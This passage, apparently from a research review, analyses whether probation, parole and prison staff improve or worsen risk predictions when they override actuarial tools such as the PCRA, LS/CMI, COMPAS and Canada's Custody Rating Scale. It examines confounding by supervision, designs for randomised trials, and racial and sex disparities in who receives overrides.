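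Some evaluators still defend adjusting scores. Sreenivasan and colleagues argued that the Static-99 and similar tools have too many methodological problems to be used alone, and that evaluators should combine them with clinical judgement. A reply, *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water*, contends that this combination makes more errors than the tool alone. To improve on even a weak tool, an evaluator must have information that predicts reoffending and use it consistently. The Canadian field study suggests that officers had some of this information but did not use it consistently.

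### Prison ratings in Canada

Parole officers in Canada's federal prisons rate each new prisoner's reintegration potential, an estimate of how likely the person is to return to the community successfully. Lowering this rating is therefore equivalent to raising a risk level. For non-Aboriginal men, the calculation combines a measure of reoffending risk, a rating of past and other fixed risk factors, and the Custody Rating Scale. Staff also use the Custody Rating Scale for the security placements that a federal audit later examined.

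The Correctional Service of Canada's *Reintegration potential ratings* (2014) covers 11,357 non-Aboriginal men who entered prison over three years. Parole officers overrode 31 percent of the ratings, lowering about 3,200 (91 percent of the overrides) and raising about 320. If officers had chosen men and directions at random, this imbalance would have occurred only if at least 82 percent of the men had started at the most favourable rating.

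The agency's researchers compared both ratings with disciplinary charges and placement in segregation during imprisonment, and with whether officials suspended or revoked the person's conditional release afterwards. For most men with an override, the original rating was the better guide to their later conduct. Results were similar for Aboriginal men and for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal women.

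These outcomes depend partly on staff decisions, which should have made the overrides look more accurate. An officer who sees a poor rating may watch that person more closely, report more breaches and suspend a release sooner. The rating would then look accurate even if the person behaved no worse than anyone else. The original ratings still predicted the outcomes better, so the result is stronger than it first appears.

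The release outcomes are incomplete, though, because an unfavourable rating might delay or help prevent someone's conditional release, and a person who isn't released can't have their release revoked. This doesn't affect the prison outcomes, since everyone in the study spent time in custody. The finding also applies to most overrides, not all. The agency's summary doesn't separate the 320 or so favourable overrides from the 3,200 unfavourable ones, so it can't show whether officers did better when they made a rating more favourable, as federal probation officers in the United States seem to have done when they lowered a risk level.

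### COMPAS in a New Mexico jail

The Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center in New Mexico uses COMPAS to predict misconduct inside the jail. Staff complete it within 72 hours of admission, and it recommends minimum, medium or maximum security. Staff can override the recommendation for any of 14 approved reasons, including threats against staff and developmental disability.

In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for the jail, Severson (2026) counts 3,527 overrides among 73,992 classifications from 2021 to 2024, a rate of 4.8 percent. The yearly rate stayed between 3.5 and 5.9 percent. The report doesn't separate upward from downward overrides, so it can't show whether jail staff lean toward caution, as Canadian parole officers do.

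Severson's study doesn't test whether the overrides were right either. Severson left overridden cases out of the accuracy tests because staff judgement or jail policy had replaced the recommendation. That is reasonable for studying placements that followed COMPAS, but it excludes the cases in which staff and the tool disagreed. Each of those people still had an original recommendation, and the jail recorded their misconduct, so a researcher could compare the original and final security levels for all 3,527 overrides, more than in any of the youth studies.

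The report treats the low override rate as a sign that staff apply COMPAS objectively and reliably. The low rate shows that staff usually accept the tool's recommendations, but it doesn't show whether they save overrides for real exceptions or make the few they do carelessly.

Staff had room to improve on the tool. Across 40,170 bookings without an override, its AUC for any misconduct was 0.585, weaker than most results for reoffending in the community. At least one infraction occurred in 9.9 percent of minimum-security bookings, 16.6 percent of medium and 26.6 percent of maximum. Much of that difference arose because people at higher levels stayed longer and had more days on which to break a rule. For every 1,000 people held for 30 days, there were about 235 infractions at minimum security, 240 at medium and 276 at maximum.

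By that measure, moving someone from minimum to medium changes the expected number of infractions by only about 2 percent. The levels differ more on other measures. After 90 days in jail, an estimated 32.5 percent of people at minimum security and 39.7 percent at medium would have had a first infraction. On any of these measures, an override between the two levels can't make predictions of misconduct much more or less accurate, although it can change where a person lives in the jail and how closely staff guard them.

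## Whether overrides change reoffending

Almost all the evidence on the accuracy of overrides comes from records of what people did after staff had acted on the new risk level. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done under the original level. An override changes the supervision a person gets as well as the forecast in their file, so if that supervision affects reoffending, later arrests are a poor test of the forecast.

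### How supervision can disguise an override

Suppose again that 20 percent of people at the moderate level reoffend and 40 percent at the high level do. Officers rightly raise 100 people from moderate to high, because 40 of them would have reoffended under moderate supervision. The extra meetings and treatment then keep half of those 40 from reoffending. A researcher checking the records finds that 20 of the 100 reoffended, the usual moderate rate, and concludes that the officers misjudged the whole group.

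The error can also favour the officers. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 would have reoffended, so the officers had no reason to raise their risk levels. Closer supervision causes a few to lose their jobs and uncovers offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Police arrest 30, which makes the overrides look partly justified.

Closer supervision could plausibly reduce or increase reoffending. Doleac and LaForest (2022) point out that supervision can connect people with help for work and housing, but can also harm them, for instance when they have to take time off work to meet an officer. They treat the net effect as an open empirical question. Closer supervision can also uncover more violations, but this is easier to account for. Many of these are technical violations, which researchers usually count separately from new arrests, and both federal studies left them out.

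Technical violations still affect measures of reoffending that leave them out. If an officer sends someone back to prison for missing appointments, that person can't commit a burglary in the community that month. Strict supervision can therefore lower the number of new arrests without changing how people behave.

It helps to write the comparison as a sum. Let D be the difference in reoffending between people with an upward override and similar people whose level officers left alone. Then

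D = S + E,

where S is how much more likely the chosen people were to reoffend in the first place, and E is the effect of the extra supervision. In the first example S is +20 points and E is −20, so D is zero. In the second, S is zero and E is +10. Case records give only D. In the smaller federal study, published in Federal Probation (2016), D was within two percentage points of zero for every kind of upward move. That fits officers who chose people no riskier than average and supervision that did nothing. It also fits officers who chose well and supervision that worked.

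Cohen and colleagues cite matching arrest rates of 15.0 percent, but these can't show which of these readings is correct, because both rates are based on the same arrests. To learn about E, a researcher needs the arrest rate of comparable people who didn't get the extra supervision.

### The federal matched comparison

Cohen and colleagues estimated each person's chance of getting an override from their scores in five areas of the PCRA, their age, sex and race, and the federal district where they lived. They paired each person who had an override with someone who had nearly the same estimated chance but no override. This gave 25,180 pairs, covering 92 percent of the people with overrides, and the two groups had almost identical average PCRA scores (6.49 and 6.46). They didn't match on the type of offence because doing so would have excluded too many people convicted of sexual offences.

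Cohen and colleagues then compared the groups' odds of arrest (the number of people arrested divided by the number not arrested). The odds for people with an override were 0.43 times the odds for those without one. The researchers concluded that people with overrides were much less likely to reoffend than similar people without them.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the statistical model also controlled for supervision level, using the level set after any override. It therefore compared a man who scored low, but whom an officer moved to high supervision, with people whose scores had put them there. He would look less risky than them even if he were just as risky as others with his score.

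The published figures allow an estimate of how much of the gap comes from this. Officers raised about 17,000 people to the high level, roughly 6,000 of them from low, 5,800 from low/moderate and 5,100 from moderate. Among the matched people without an override, the two-year arrest rates at those three levels were about 6, 18 and 29 percent. If the people officers raised had kept the rates of their original levels, police would have arrested about 17 percent of them, and the actual figure was 16.9 percent. Matched people who scored high without an override had a rate of about 39 percent, and comparing 17 percent with 39 percent gives an odds ratio of about 0.3. So a ratio well below 1 would appear even if officers had chosen at random and supervision had no effect.

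The results for different kinds of override fit this explanation, because the further up officers moved people, the riskier the group the model compared them with. The odds ratio was 0.30 for overrides under the sexual-offence policy, which mostly moved people straight to the high level, and 0.49 for discretionary overrides, which mostly moved them up one level.

People whom officers raised to high had about as many contacts as people who scored high, so differences in supervision can't easily explain why police arrested so many fewer of those whom officers had raised. The matched comparison is therefore good evidence that people whom officers raised to a level were less risky than people who scored at that level. Police arrested them at about the same rate as others with the same original score, so we again can't separate S from E to tell whether they were riskier than that group.

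Not matching people on offence matters most for the sexual-offence policy. *Explaining Male Sex Offender Recidivism* (2023) found evidence that differences in community supervision contribute to the gap in reoffending between people convicted of sexual offences and other people. A comparison that mixes the two groups may therefore reflect differences in how officers supervise them, as well as differences in risk.

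### Georgia's parole overrides

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of overrides comes from Georgia, and its result favours the officers. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people Georgia released on parole from 2013 to 2015. Powell worked for the state's supervision department, which supplied the data. Georgia's tool gives a score from 1 to 10, and the state recommends standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The study used only the 8,352 cases with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9) and counted any new felony or misdemeanour arrest within three years.

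They estimated the effects five times, adding control variables each time. The figures below are percentage-point differences in the arrest rate compared with people whose officers followed the recommendation.

| Control variables added | Upward override | Downward override |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.4 | +1.5 |
| Demographics | −8.0 | +1.1 |
| Criminal history | −6.0 | −0.5 |
| Conditions of supervision | −6.6 | −1.0 |
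| Supervision activities | −5.2 | −1.1 |

All five estimates for upward overrides are statistically significant, and none of those for downward overrides are. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers reduce reoffending when they raise the level and do no harm when they lower it.

The paper is a draft, and its figures are inconsistent. One table lists 1,254 upward and 941 downward overrides, but the rows of another add up to 941 upward and 1,254 downward. The averages for the whole sample fit the second table, so Georgia's officers probably overrode more people downward than upward, at least near the cut-offs. Some percentages in the text also differ from those in the tables. No new version seems to have appeared since October 2023.

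A more serious problem is the claim that the design relies on the random assignment of parole officers. Random assignment would give every officer a similar mix of people, but each officer then chooses whom to raise, and that choice is not random. Assamidanov and Powell compare the people whom officers raised with those they left alone, and their equations don't include which officer handled each case, so the estimates make no use of the random assignment.

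The cut-offs don't help either. A check in the paper's appendix finds that people on either side of the line are alike, as expected if it is largely luck whether someone scores 5 or 6. That doesn't show whether, among people who all scored 5, those whom the officer raised resembled those whom the officer didn't.

People with upward overrides differed from people whose officers followed the recommendation. They had spent longer in prison (2.5 years on average, against 1.7) and had more convictions for violence. They were also about a year older and had fewer earlier arrests for property crimes and drugs. Assamidanov and Powell acknowledge these differences but argue that the true effect must be larger than their estimate. They reason that officers give upward overrides to people who are more likely to reoffend, so if those people still reoffend less, the comparison understates the effect.

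They assume that S is positive. The Quebec records give reason to doubt this, because officers there mostly raised the risk levels of people with low scores and a violent or sexual conviction. Such people may worry an officer but not be especially likely to be arrested. The federal records, where D was close to zero, don't support the assumption any better.

The Georgia estimates are also evidence against the assumption. When Assamidanov and Powell added criminal history to the model, the estimated effect shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points. It would have grown if officers had been raising people whose records predicted more arrests, so the people they raised evidently had records that predicted fewer. If other factors that officers knew about but the data left out worked in the same direction, the true effect is smaller than the estimates and could be zero.

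Part of the gap also comes from the choice of comparison group. The people whose officers followed the recommendation include 1,407 for whom the state recommended specialised supervision. These people had the highest arrest rate, 68.1 percent, and officers could not raise their supervision level any further. It is fairer to compare people who had the same recommendation.

| Recommended level | Arrested, officer followed it | Arrested, officer raised it | Difference |
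|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | −2.7 points |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | −7.0 points |

The gap, averaged over the people with upward overrides, is now 5.3 points instead of 7.4, before any other adjustment. Chance could explain the difference at the standard level but could not easily explain the one at the high level. A real effect only among higher-risk people would fit the risk principle, which is some reason to take the Georgia result seriously. Such an effect would not support moving people with low scores to a higher level, and they make up the largest group of overrides in the federal system.

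The last row of estimates is the hardest to interpret because it controls for "supervision activities", which come from records of things like drug tests, programme attendance and violations. An override changes how many of these a person has, so controlling for them removes part of the effect the model is supposed to measure. Assamidanov and Powell also don't adjust arrests for time people spent back in prison for breaking parole rules. If officers returned more people to prison after raising their risk level, arrests would fall for that reason alone.

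The evidence supports the downward overrides better than the upward ones. People given downward overrides had more earlier felony arrests (an average of 6.2, against 5.6) and more past parole revocations than people whose officers followed the recommendation, but police later arrested both groups at about the same rate. The final estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so a large increase in reoffending is unlikely. Either lighter supervision made little difference to these people, or the officers had noticed something reassuring that wasn't in the records.

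### Whether closer supervision prevents crime

Experiments on supervision offer a way to separate S from E. If researchers know roughly the effect of extra supervision, they can subtract it from D to see how well officers chose.

The best-known experiment on low-risk people took place in Philadelphia in 2007 and 2008. According to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, researchers randomly assigned 1,559 people on probation or parole to ordinary supervision or to much lighter supervision. Officers providing the lighter supervision had about 400 people each and saw each person once every six months, with a phone call in between. Contacts fell by about 45 percent. After a year, the groups did not differ significantly in how many people faced new charges, how soon or how often they were charged, or how serious the offences were. A follow-up at 18 months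 also found no significant differences.

A finding of no significant difference does not rule out a small one. If about 15 percent of each group had faced new charges, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. About 18 percent of the people assigned to light supervision never received it, which would shrink any measured effect. The experiment also reduced supervision from the ordinary level, while an upward override increases it.

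Another Philadelphia experiment is closer to an upward override. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) describes how Hyatt and Barnes assigned 447 people on probation to intensive supervision, with at least twice as many meetings, home visits, phone calls and drug tests as a control group. After 12 months the two groups had the same rate of offending. The paper also cites a Pennsylvania study by LaForest-Tucker, in which more intense parole supervision led to more violations but had little effect on arrests.

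In 2012, a new federal courts policy told officers to limit their contact with low-risk people. In the same issue of Federal Probation as the smaller override study, Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp report that the median number of monthly contacts with low-risk people fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The share of low-risk people arrested within a year fell from 6 percent before the policy to 4 percent after it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Arrests also fell among high-risk people, from 30 to 26 percent, although officers saw them as often as before, so something other than reduced contact was evidently reducing arrests. Still, there is no sign that less contact made low-risk people more dangerous.

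Only one small study has looked at the effect of overrides on people convicted of sexual offences who are on probation. Researchers followed 133 men and women who had to attend specialised treatment in a suburban county that uses the Texas Risk Assessment System. Low-risk people complied with probation and treatment more often than moderate-risk people. The researchers had a second assessment, from a year later, for 75 people. Officers kept 48 of them under closer supervision than their scores called for and moved the other 27 to the level that matched their scores. The researchers found some support for the idea that close supervision of low-risk people leads to more problems with compliance.

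This result can't show whether the overrides or the poor compliance came first. An officer who has seen someone miss treatment sessions has a reason not to relax their supervision, so poor compliance may have caused the overrides. Someone with more appointments also has more chances to miss one. Compliance also isn't the same as reoffending, and Doleac and LaForest note that it is unclear whether technical violations predict future crime at all.

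Other researchers have studied how long people are supervised, or whether they are supervised at all. Illinois cut supervision after prison from 12 months to 6 for people convicted of less serious felonies. Brinkman and colleagues found that returns to prison fell by about 10 percentage points, almost entirely because officials sent fewer people back for breaking supervision rules. Returns for new crimes didn't change.

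The strongest evidence that supervision can reduce reoffending comes from England and Wales. From February 2015, people released from prison sentences of under a year had to complete 12 months of supervision, where previously they had none. *From Custody to Community* (Gehrsitz, Grant and McIntyre, 2026) compared people who had offended just before and just after the change. Supervision reduced reoffending by 15 percent in the first four weeks, partly because officers recalled some people to prison, usually for 14 days. Three years after release, reoffending was still 5.5 percent lower, long after any recall could have kept people in prison. The reductions were larger for people who spent longer in the stricter first phase of supervision.

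Gehrsitz and colleagues contrast their result with studies from the United States, most of which found that more supervision had no effect, and one of which found that it made things worse. They also point out that many of those studies had only a few hundred participants. Their own study compared some supervision with none, and the first monthly meeting may do more good than the third. The American experiments are therefore the better guide for a low-risk person who already has an officer, and they suggest that E is close to zero. If so, S was also close to zero in the federal records, and officers weren't picking out riskier people.

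### How much crime the federal overrides would have to prevent

Most federal overrides would not have improved the forecast, even under a generous estimate of how many arrests supervision prevents. An upward override improves the forecast only if the person's chance of arrest, without the extra supervision, is above the midpoint between the two levels' arrest rates. The table shows what share of arrests the extra supervision must have prevented for each kind of move to reach that midpoint, based on 12-month arrest rates from the smaller federal study.

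| Move | Actual arrest rate | Midpoint | Share prevented to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to low/moderate | 3.6% | 7.5% | 52% |
| Low to moderate | 4.8% | 12.5% | 62% |
| Low to high | 4.2% | 18.0% | 77% |
| Low/moderate to high | 10.8% | 21.5% | 50% |
| Low/moderate to moderate | 12.6% | 16.0% | 21% |
| Moderate to high | 21.0% | 26.5% | 21% |

None of the studies above found an effect close to 50 percent. The largest estimate from England and Wales is 15 percent, for the first month only. If the extra supervision caused the whole difference in Georgia, it prevented 9 to 13 percent of arrests. So the case against raising people from the low level, or by two levels at once, still holds even if supervision prevented some of the reoffending that officers had correctly predicted.

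The loss of accuracy is smaller in the last two rows. If extra supervision prevented 15 percent of arrests, raising people one level from low/moderate or moderate would have made the forecasts only slightly less accurate. But this calculation favors the officers, because it assumes that close supervision prevented arrests among people they had raised and none among people who scored at the higher level and got the same supervision. If supervision worked equally well for both groups, it would have had to prevent more than half of all arrests for even these moves to leave the forecasts as accurate as before.

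### Designs that would separate the two

A researcher can estimate E without an experiment by comparing officers. Suppose a computer assigns people to officers at random, so that caseloads start out alike, and lenient officers raise 10 percent of their caseload while strict officers raise 30 percent. If police later arrest 30 percent of the people with lenient officers and 29 percent of those with strict ones, then 20 extra overrides per 100 people are associated with one fewer arrest, or about 5 fewer arrests per 100 overrides. The estimate applies to people whom strict officers would raise and lenient ones wouldn't, which is the group a policy change would affect.

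Georgia may have had the right conditions for this, if it really assigned officers at random, but Assamidanov and Powell would have needed to record which officer handled each case and compare whole caseloads instead of individuals. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) developed a related method for bail, where researchers can observe misconduct only among people judges release. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

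The method is harder to use in probation and parole than in bail. A bail judge makes one decision, but an officer who overrides a score often goes on to supervise the same person for a year or more. Officers who raise many people's risk levels may also be stricter with everyone, or better at finding them jobs, and a researcher comparing officers would mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the overrides. An agency could avoid this by having one officer do the assessment and another do the supervising. A researcher would also need about 33,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 30 to 29 percent.

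Agencies could also compare people just above and just below a cut-off, who are nearly alike but get different supervision. This would take little work, because the scores are already on file, and it would give a local estimate of E. But the estimate would cover only people near the cut-off, and the people officers choose for overrides may be quite different from them.

A randomised trial of the overrides themselves would be more convincing and need fewer people. Federal officers already need a supervisor's approval to override a score. Once a supervisor had approved an upward override, a computer would randomly assign the person to the higher level or the original one. Comparing these two groups would give E, the effect of the extra supervision on the people whose level officers want to raise. Comparing those kept at the original level with people who had the same score but no override request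 would give S. Neither group in this second comparison would get extra supervision, so its effect could not mask whether the officers had chosen well.

An agency would have to exempt urgent cases, such as a credible threat against a particular person, so the trial would provide no evidence about them. For the rest, about 3,000 people in each group would give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the arrest rate from 15 to 12.5 percent. Federal officers made about 5,500 overrides a year in the period that Cohen and colleagues studied, enough to supply the whole sample in little more than a year.

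## Who is overridden

A trial like that would draw heavily on a small and fairly recognisable group of people, at least in Quebec. Officers there changed the risk level of only 4.1 percent of the 15,744 people in Frechette and Lussier's sample, but they changed it for more than half of the people in one subgroup.

Frechette and Lussier used a decision tree to identify that group. This method splits the sample by the single characteristic that best separates people with an override from people without one, then repeats the process within each part. The characteristics available for splitting were 130 LS/CMI items, the total score, the current offence, past convictions, age, sex, schooling and work. They limited the tree to three rounds of splitting.

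| Group | Share with an override |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.1% |
| Score 0–10 | 12.6% |
| Score 0–10, violent or sexual conviction | 29.8% |
| Score 0–10, violent or sexual conviction, seen as intimidating or controlling | 54.1% |
| Score 0–10, other conviction | 6.3% |
| Score 11–22 | 3.6% |
| Score 23–43 | 1.2% |

The first division fell between scores of 10 and 11, the border between low and moderate risk. Nearly all the overrides below that line were upward, including all of those in the 54.1 percent group. The percentages imply that about 750 people had a low score and a violent or sexual conviction. They were less than 5 percent of the caseload but accounted for about a third of all overrides.

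The score and the conviction are on record, but the third round of splits depends more on the officer's impressions. Among low scorers with other convictions, officers more often overrode the level, usually upward, when the person seemed to deny or minimise the offence. Among people who scored 11 to 22, those with a note of inappropriate sexual activities were about twice as likely to be overridden upward as the sample as a whole.

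Such impressions may be sound. A man who controls and intimidates his partner could be dangerous to that partner even if he has a job, no drug problem and a low score. Officers still left nearly half of the most suspect group at a low level, so they weren't applying a blanket rule. Frechette and Lussier found no sign that Quebec had one.

### Work, schooling, age and cut-offs

Officers overrode the risk levels of people with regular work more than three times as often as those of people who were frequently unemployed.

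| | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly employed | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Frequently unemployed | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Finished high school | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Did not finish high school | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Aged 18–25 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Aged 56 or over | 7.0% | 1.3% |

The chance of a downward override hardly depends on any of these factors. The chance of an upward override is four to six times as high for the employed and the oldest group as for the unemployed and the youngest.

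Officers probably did not hold a steady job against people. People with jobs and diplomas get fewer points, so more of them start at a low level, where almost the only possible override is upward. People whom officers raised had an average score of 10.5, compared with 19.6 for those they lowered and 20.6 for people without an override. Once the decision tree accounted for the score, it did not use work, schooling or age. Even so, upward overrides mostly affect people with something to lose from extra appointments, such as a job they have to leave to attend.

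Closeness to a cut-off also matters, but apparently only for downward overrides. People whom officers raised were on average 3.2 points short of the next level, which is close to the 3.5 points expected for someone picked at random from the low level, since that level covers only six scores (5 to 10). People whom officers lowered were on average 3.4 points above the level below, compared with about 5 points for people picked at random from the moderate and high levels if scores were spread evenly. Frechette and Lussier cite one earlier study in which overrides in both directions clustered near the cut-offs and another in which only downward overrides did.

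A person who scores one point above a cutoff is probably much like a person who scores one point below it. So officers who lower people near the cutoff are choosing the cases where moving someone down one level is least likely to be a serious mistake. Ray, who scored 11, one point above the low range, would be a natural candidate.

### Sexual offences in three systems

The sharpest contrast in Quebec is by type of conviction. The rates below come from the published shares of each group.

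| Current conviction | People | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 520 | 18.7% | 0.6% |
| Violent | 4,676 | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| Property | 3,668 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Drugs | 3,054 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Other | 3,826 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Officers raised the risk ratings of people with a sexual conviction about twenty times as often as those of people with a drug conviction. They lowered ratings for drug convictions slightly more often than they raised them. A violent conviction had a much weaker effect than a sexual one. If officers were weighing only how serious a new offence would be, a record of serious assault should have worried them more than it seems to have, though the violent category also includes many minor assaults.

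Ontario's officers overrode scores far more often than Quebec's. In Ontario's 2004 cohort, people with a sexual conviction were a little over twice as likely as everyone else to have an override. In Quebec, they were more than five times as likely (about 19 percent against 3.6 percent). People with sexual convictions still accounted for roughly 15 percent of all overrides in each province.

In the United States federal system, the share was at least 45 percent because a written policy required officers to raise these cases. The policy determined how many people got an override and who they were, including the racial makeup of the group.

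### Race in the United States and Ontario

Cohen and colleagues found that federal overrides fell disproportionately on white people, largely because of the sexual-offence policy. A rule can produce such a disparity without mentioning race. Suppose that 8 percent of the white people and 3 percent of the Black people on a caseload have a sexual conviction. The rule requires an upward override for all of them, and officers choose one for 5 percent of everyone else, regardless of race. About 13 percent of the white people and 8 percent of the Black people would then have an override, even though the officers treated both groups alike when they had a choice.

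The gap is reversed in Georgia. In the sample of parolees with scores next to a cut-off, 35 percent of those whom officers moved up were white, compared with 43 percent of those whose officers followed the recommendation. The odds of being moved up rather than left unchanged were therefore about 1.4 times as high for people who weren't white, a difference too large to put down to chance.

Georgia's officers may have raised some people's levels because those people had longer prison terms and more violent records, rather than because of bias. The comparison group also includes people already recommended for the top level. Leaving them out would widen the racial gap if a smaller share of them were white than in the rest of the sample, and narrow it if a larger share were.

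Published research on Ontario covers the accuracy of overrides more than who receives them. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2015), in *The predictive validity of the LS/CMI with Aboriginal offenders in Canada*, compared 1,692 Indigenous people with 24,758 others and found that the adjusted risk levels predicted reoffending less accurately than the original levels in both groups. That result is equally compatible with officers making mistakes evenly across the groups and with officers raising one group's risk levels much more readily than the other's, on poor grounds in both cases. Orton and colleagues later found that the use of overrides in the province differed by race.

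### Indigenous and Black people in Canada's federal prisons

Much better data exist for Canada's federal prisons. When someone arrives to serve two years or more, staff fill in the Custody Rating Scale, which recommends minimum, medium or maximum security. A parole officer then assesses the person's likely adjustment to prison, escape risk and danger to the public, and the head of the institution usually makes the final decision. The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) examined admissions from April 2018 to December 2021 and found that staff overrode the scale's recommendation in 30 percent of assessments, and that almost half of these overrides were to a higher security level.

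| Scale result and what staff did | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Men: minimum, raised | 46% | 33% |
| Women: minimum, raised | 53% | 27% |
| Medium, lowered | 10% | 19% |

Most overrides for Black men and women, by contrast, lowered the level.

These decisions affect how long people stay in prison, because people who start at minimum security are more likely to have parole by the first date they are eligible. Among men released on parole in this period, 11 percent of Indigenous men and 16 percent of white men got out on that date. Among women, it was 20 percent of Indigenous women and 32 percent of white women.

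The auditors also read the files of 20 Indigenous people whom staff had placed at a higher security level than the scale recommended. Prison service policy requires staff to consider whether a culturally appropriate option, such as work with an Elder or a place at a healing lodge, could reduce the person's risk. None of the 20 files contained a record that staff had done so. By law, staff may use an Indigenous person's social history only to lower the security level or leave it unchanged, so considering these options could not have raised anyone's level. Twenty hand-picked files can't show how common the omission is, but they are more direct evidence of unfair treatment than a gap in override rates.

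The prison service's own researchers, McKendy, Woodard and Keown, came to a much more favourable conclusion in *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level (OSL)* (2023). They infer that professional judgement reduced the racial differences in the scale's results. They studied 23,007 men who began a new federal sentence between April 2013 and March 2019. Staff raised the security level of 14.5 percent of the white men but only 7.7 percent of the Indigenous men and 9.0 percent of the Black men, and they lowered white men's levels least often.

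The auditors' figures are shares of the people who had a particular result on the scale, while the researchers' figures are shares of everyone. Nearly all upward overrides start from a minimum result, which 38 percent of white men received, compared with 19 percent of Indigenous men and 18 percent of Black men. The share of Indigenous and Black men whom staff could raise from minimum was therefore about half the share of white men.

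The published counts make it possible to adjust for differences in the groups' mix of results. Across the whole sample, staff raised 36.5 percent of men with a minimum result and 1.1 percent of those with a medium one. They lowered 14.2 percent of men with a medium result and 41.1 percent of those with a maximum one. Applying these four rates to each group's own mix of results gives the overrides it would have had if staff had treated everyone with the same result alike.

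| | White | Indigenous | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 14.5% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Raised, at the common rates | 14.4% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Lowered | 12.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Lowered, at the common rates | 11.6% | 17.1% | 18.1% |

Staff tended to move men of every race towards medium security, which accounts for most of the apparent leniency towards Indigenous and Black men. This shrinks the differences between any groups that start apart, and the final placements were closer together than the scale's results. But staff lowered the placements of about 90 fewer Indigenous men, and raised those of about 33 more Black men, than they would have at the common rates.

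The direction of overrides can mislead, most clearly for Black men. Staff moved almost twice as many Black men down as up, which agrees with the audit, but 24 percent of Black men had a maximum result and could only be moved down. Among men with a minimum result, staff probably raised between 40 and 50 percent of Black men, compared with about 37 percent of white men. The range for Black men is an estimate because the published figures don't divide the 134 moves from medium to maximum by race. For the difference to disappear, about 40 of those moves would have to involve Black men, who made up only about one in twelve of the men with a medium result.

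Both sources suggest that staff were less willing to lower the result for Indigenous men than for other men with the same result. But the auditors found a gap of 13 percentage points between Indigenous and other men in how often staff raised a minimum result, while the researchers' counts imply almost no gap. The periods they studied overlap by only one year, and the researchers left out about 7,300 of 38,952 admissions because of missing data, so either practice changed or the men in the two sources weren't alike.

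Regional differences may also hide part of the racial gap in the researchers' data. Staff raised 8.9 percent of new arrivals in the Prairie region, which has one of the largest populations of Indigenous prisoners, and 18.0 percent in the Quebec region. Even if Prairie staff raised Indigenous men more often than white men, the national figures might look even, because so many Indigenous men are in a region where staff raise few people of any race.

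### After the audit

The prison service accepted the auditors' recommendation in 2022. It promised to test the scale on Black men, retest it on women and Indigenous people, and review every quarter why security decisions differed from the scale's results. A separate Indigenous-led project was already developing a new way to classify Indigenous prisoners.

The tests followed within about a year. *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) found that the scale predicted misconduct in prison acceptably or better for 1,813 Black men on new sentences, and less well for 428 who had returned after a failed release. The final security levels, which reflect any overrides, were about as accurate as the scale, so overrides had made prediction neither much better nor much worse. The Correctional Service of Canada also published *Revalidation of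 the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* (2023).

The auditors were concerned that the scale might place Black people too high, and a test of this kind addresses only part of that concern. The AUC measures only how well the scale ranks Black men against one another, so it would be the same if the scale put all of them a level too high. To check for that, a researcher would have to compare Black and white men at the same level. If Black men in medium security broke fewer rules than white men there, the scale or the staff would be placing Black men too high.

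Override rates hardly changed at first. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Actuarial Tools and Professional Judgement in Offender Security Level Decisions* (2024) gives yearly figures up to March 2023, ten months after the auditors finished. Staff raised 11 percent of initial results in both 2018–19 and 2022–23, and lowered 17 percent in the first of those years and 18 percent in the second. These totals don't separate people by race, so they don't show whether the gap the auditors found narrowed or widened.

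In its 2023–24 annual report, the Office of the Correctional Investigator, Canada's ombudsman for federal prisoners, recommended that the Correctional Service of Canada effectively communicate its progress on assessment and classification research. The service responded with its *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025). It could show more clearly whether anything has improved by publishing override rates by race and by the scale's original result, which the auditors were able to calculate from the service's records.

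### Women

Officers in Quebec overrode risk levels at almost the same rate for women (4.0 percent) and men (4.1 percent). Two-thirds of the overrides for women were upward, compared with 78 percent of those for men, but the difference is uncertain because only about 69 women had their levels overridden. Several earlier studies that Frechette and Lussier reviewed found more overrides for men, especially upward ones.

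Where a woman serves her sentence may matter more. In a study of 2,831 women in Ontario, those serving their sentences in the community had a disproportionate share of overrides. The pattern was the same in Quebec for men and women together, with officers overriding about 5.3 percent of risk levels on probation and 2.3 percent in prison. Frechette and Lussier suggest that people in the community seem a more immediate threat. A higher risk level also brings closer supervision on probation, while people in prison are already supervised.

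Canada's federal prisons use a separate scale for women at later reviews of their security level. Over five years, staff departed from the women's scale in about 30 percent of decisions and from the general scale in 21 percent. Between 2018–19 and 2022–23, the share of women's results that staff raised fell from 18 to 13 percent, while the share they lowered rose from 15 to 18 percent.

At admission, staff use the same Custody Rating Scale for both sexes, although its developers built it more than 30 years ago from a sample of men. In 2014 the prison service considered a version with different weights for women but didn't adopt it. Staff therefore have a fair reason to doubt the scale's results for women. But this doesn't by itself explain why they raised the security level of 53 percent of Indigenous women with a minimum result and 27 percent of other women, since the original sample included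 neither group. The gap would be justified only if the scale underestimated the risk of Indigenous women in particular.

### Separating bias from a difference in cases

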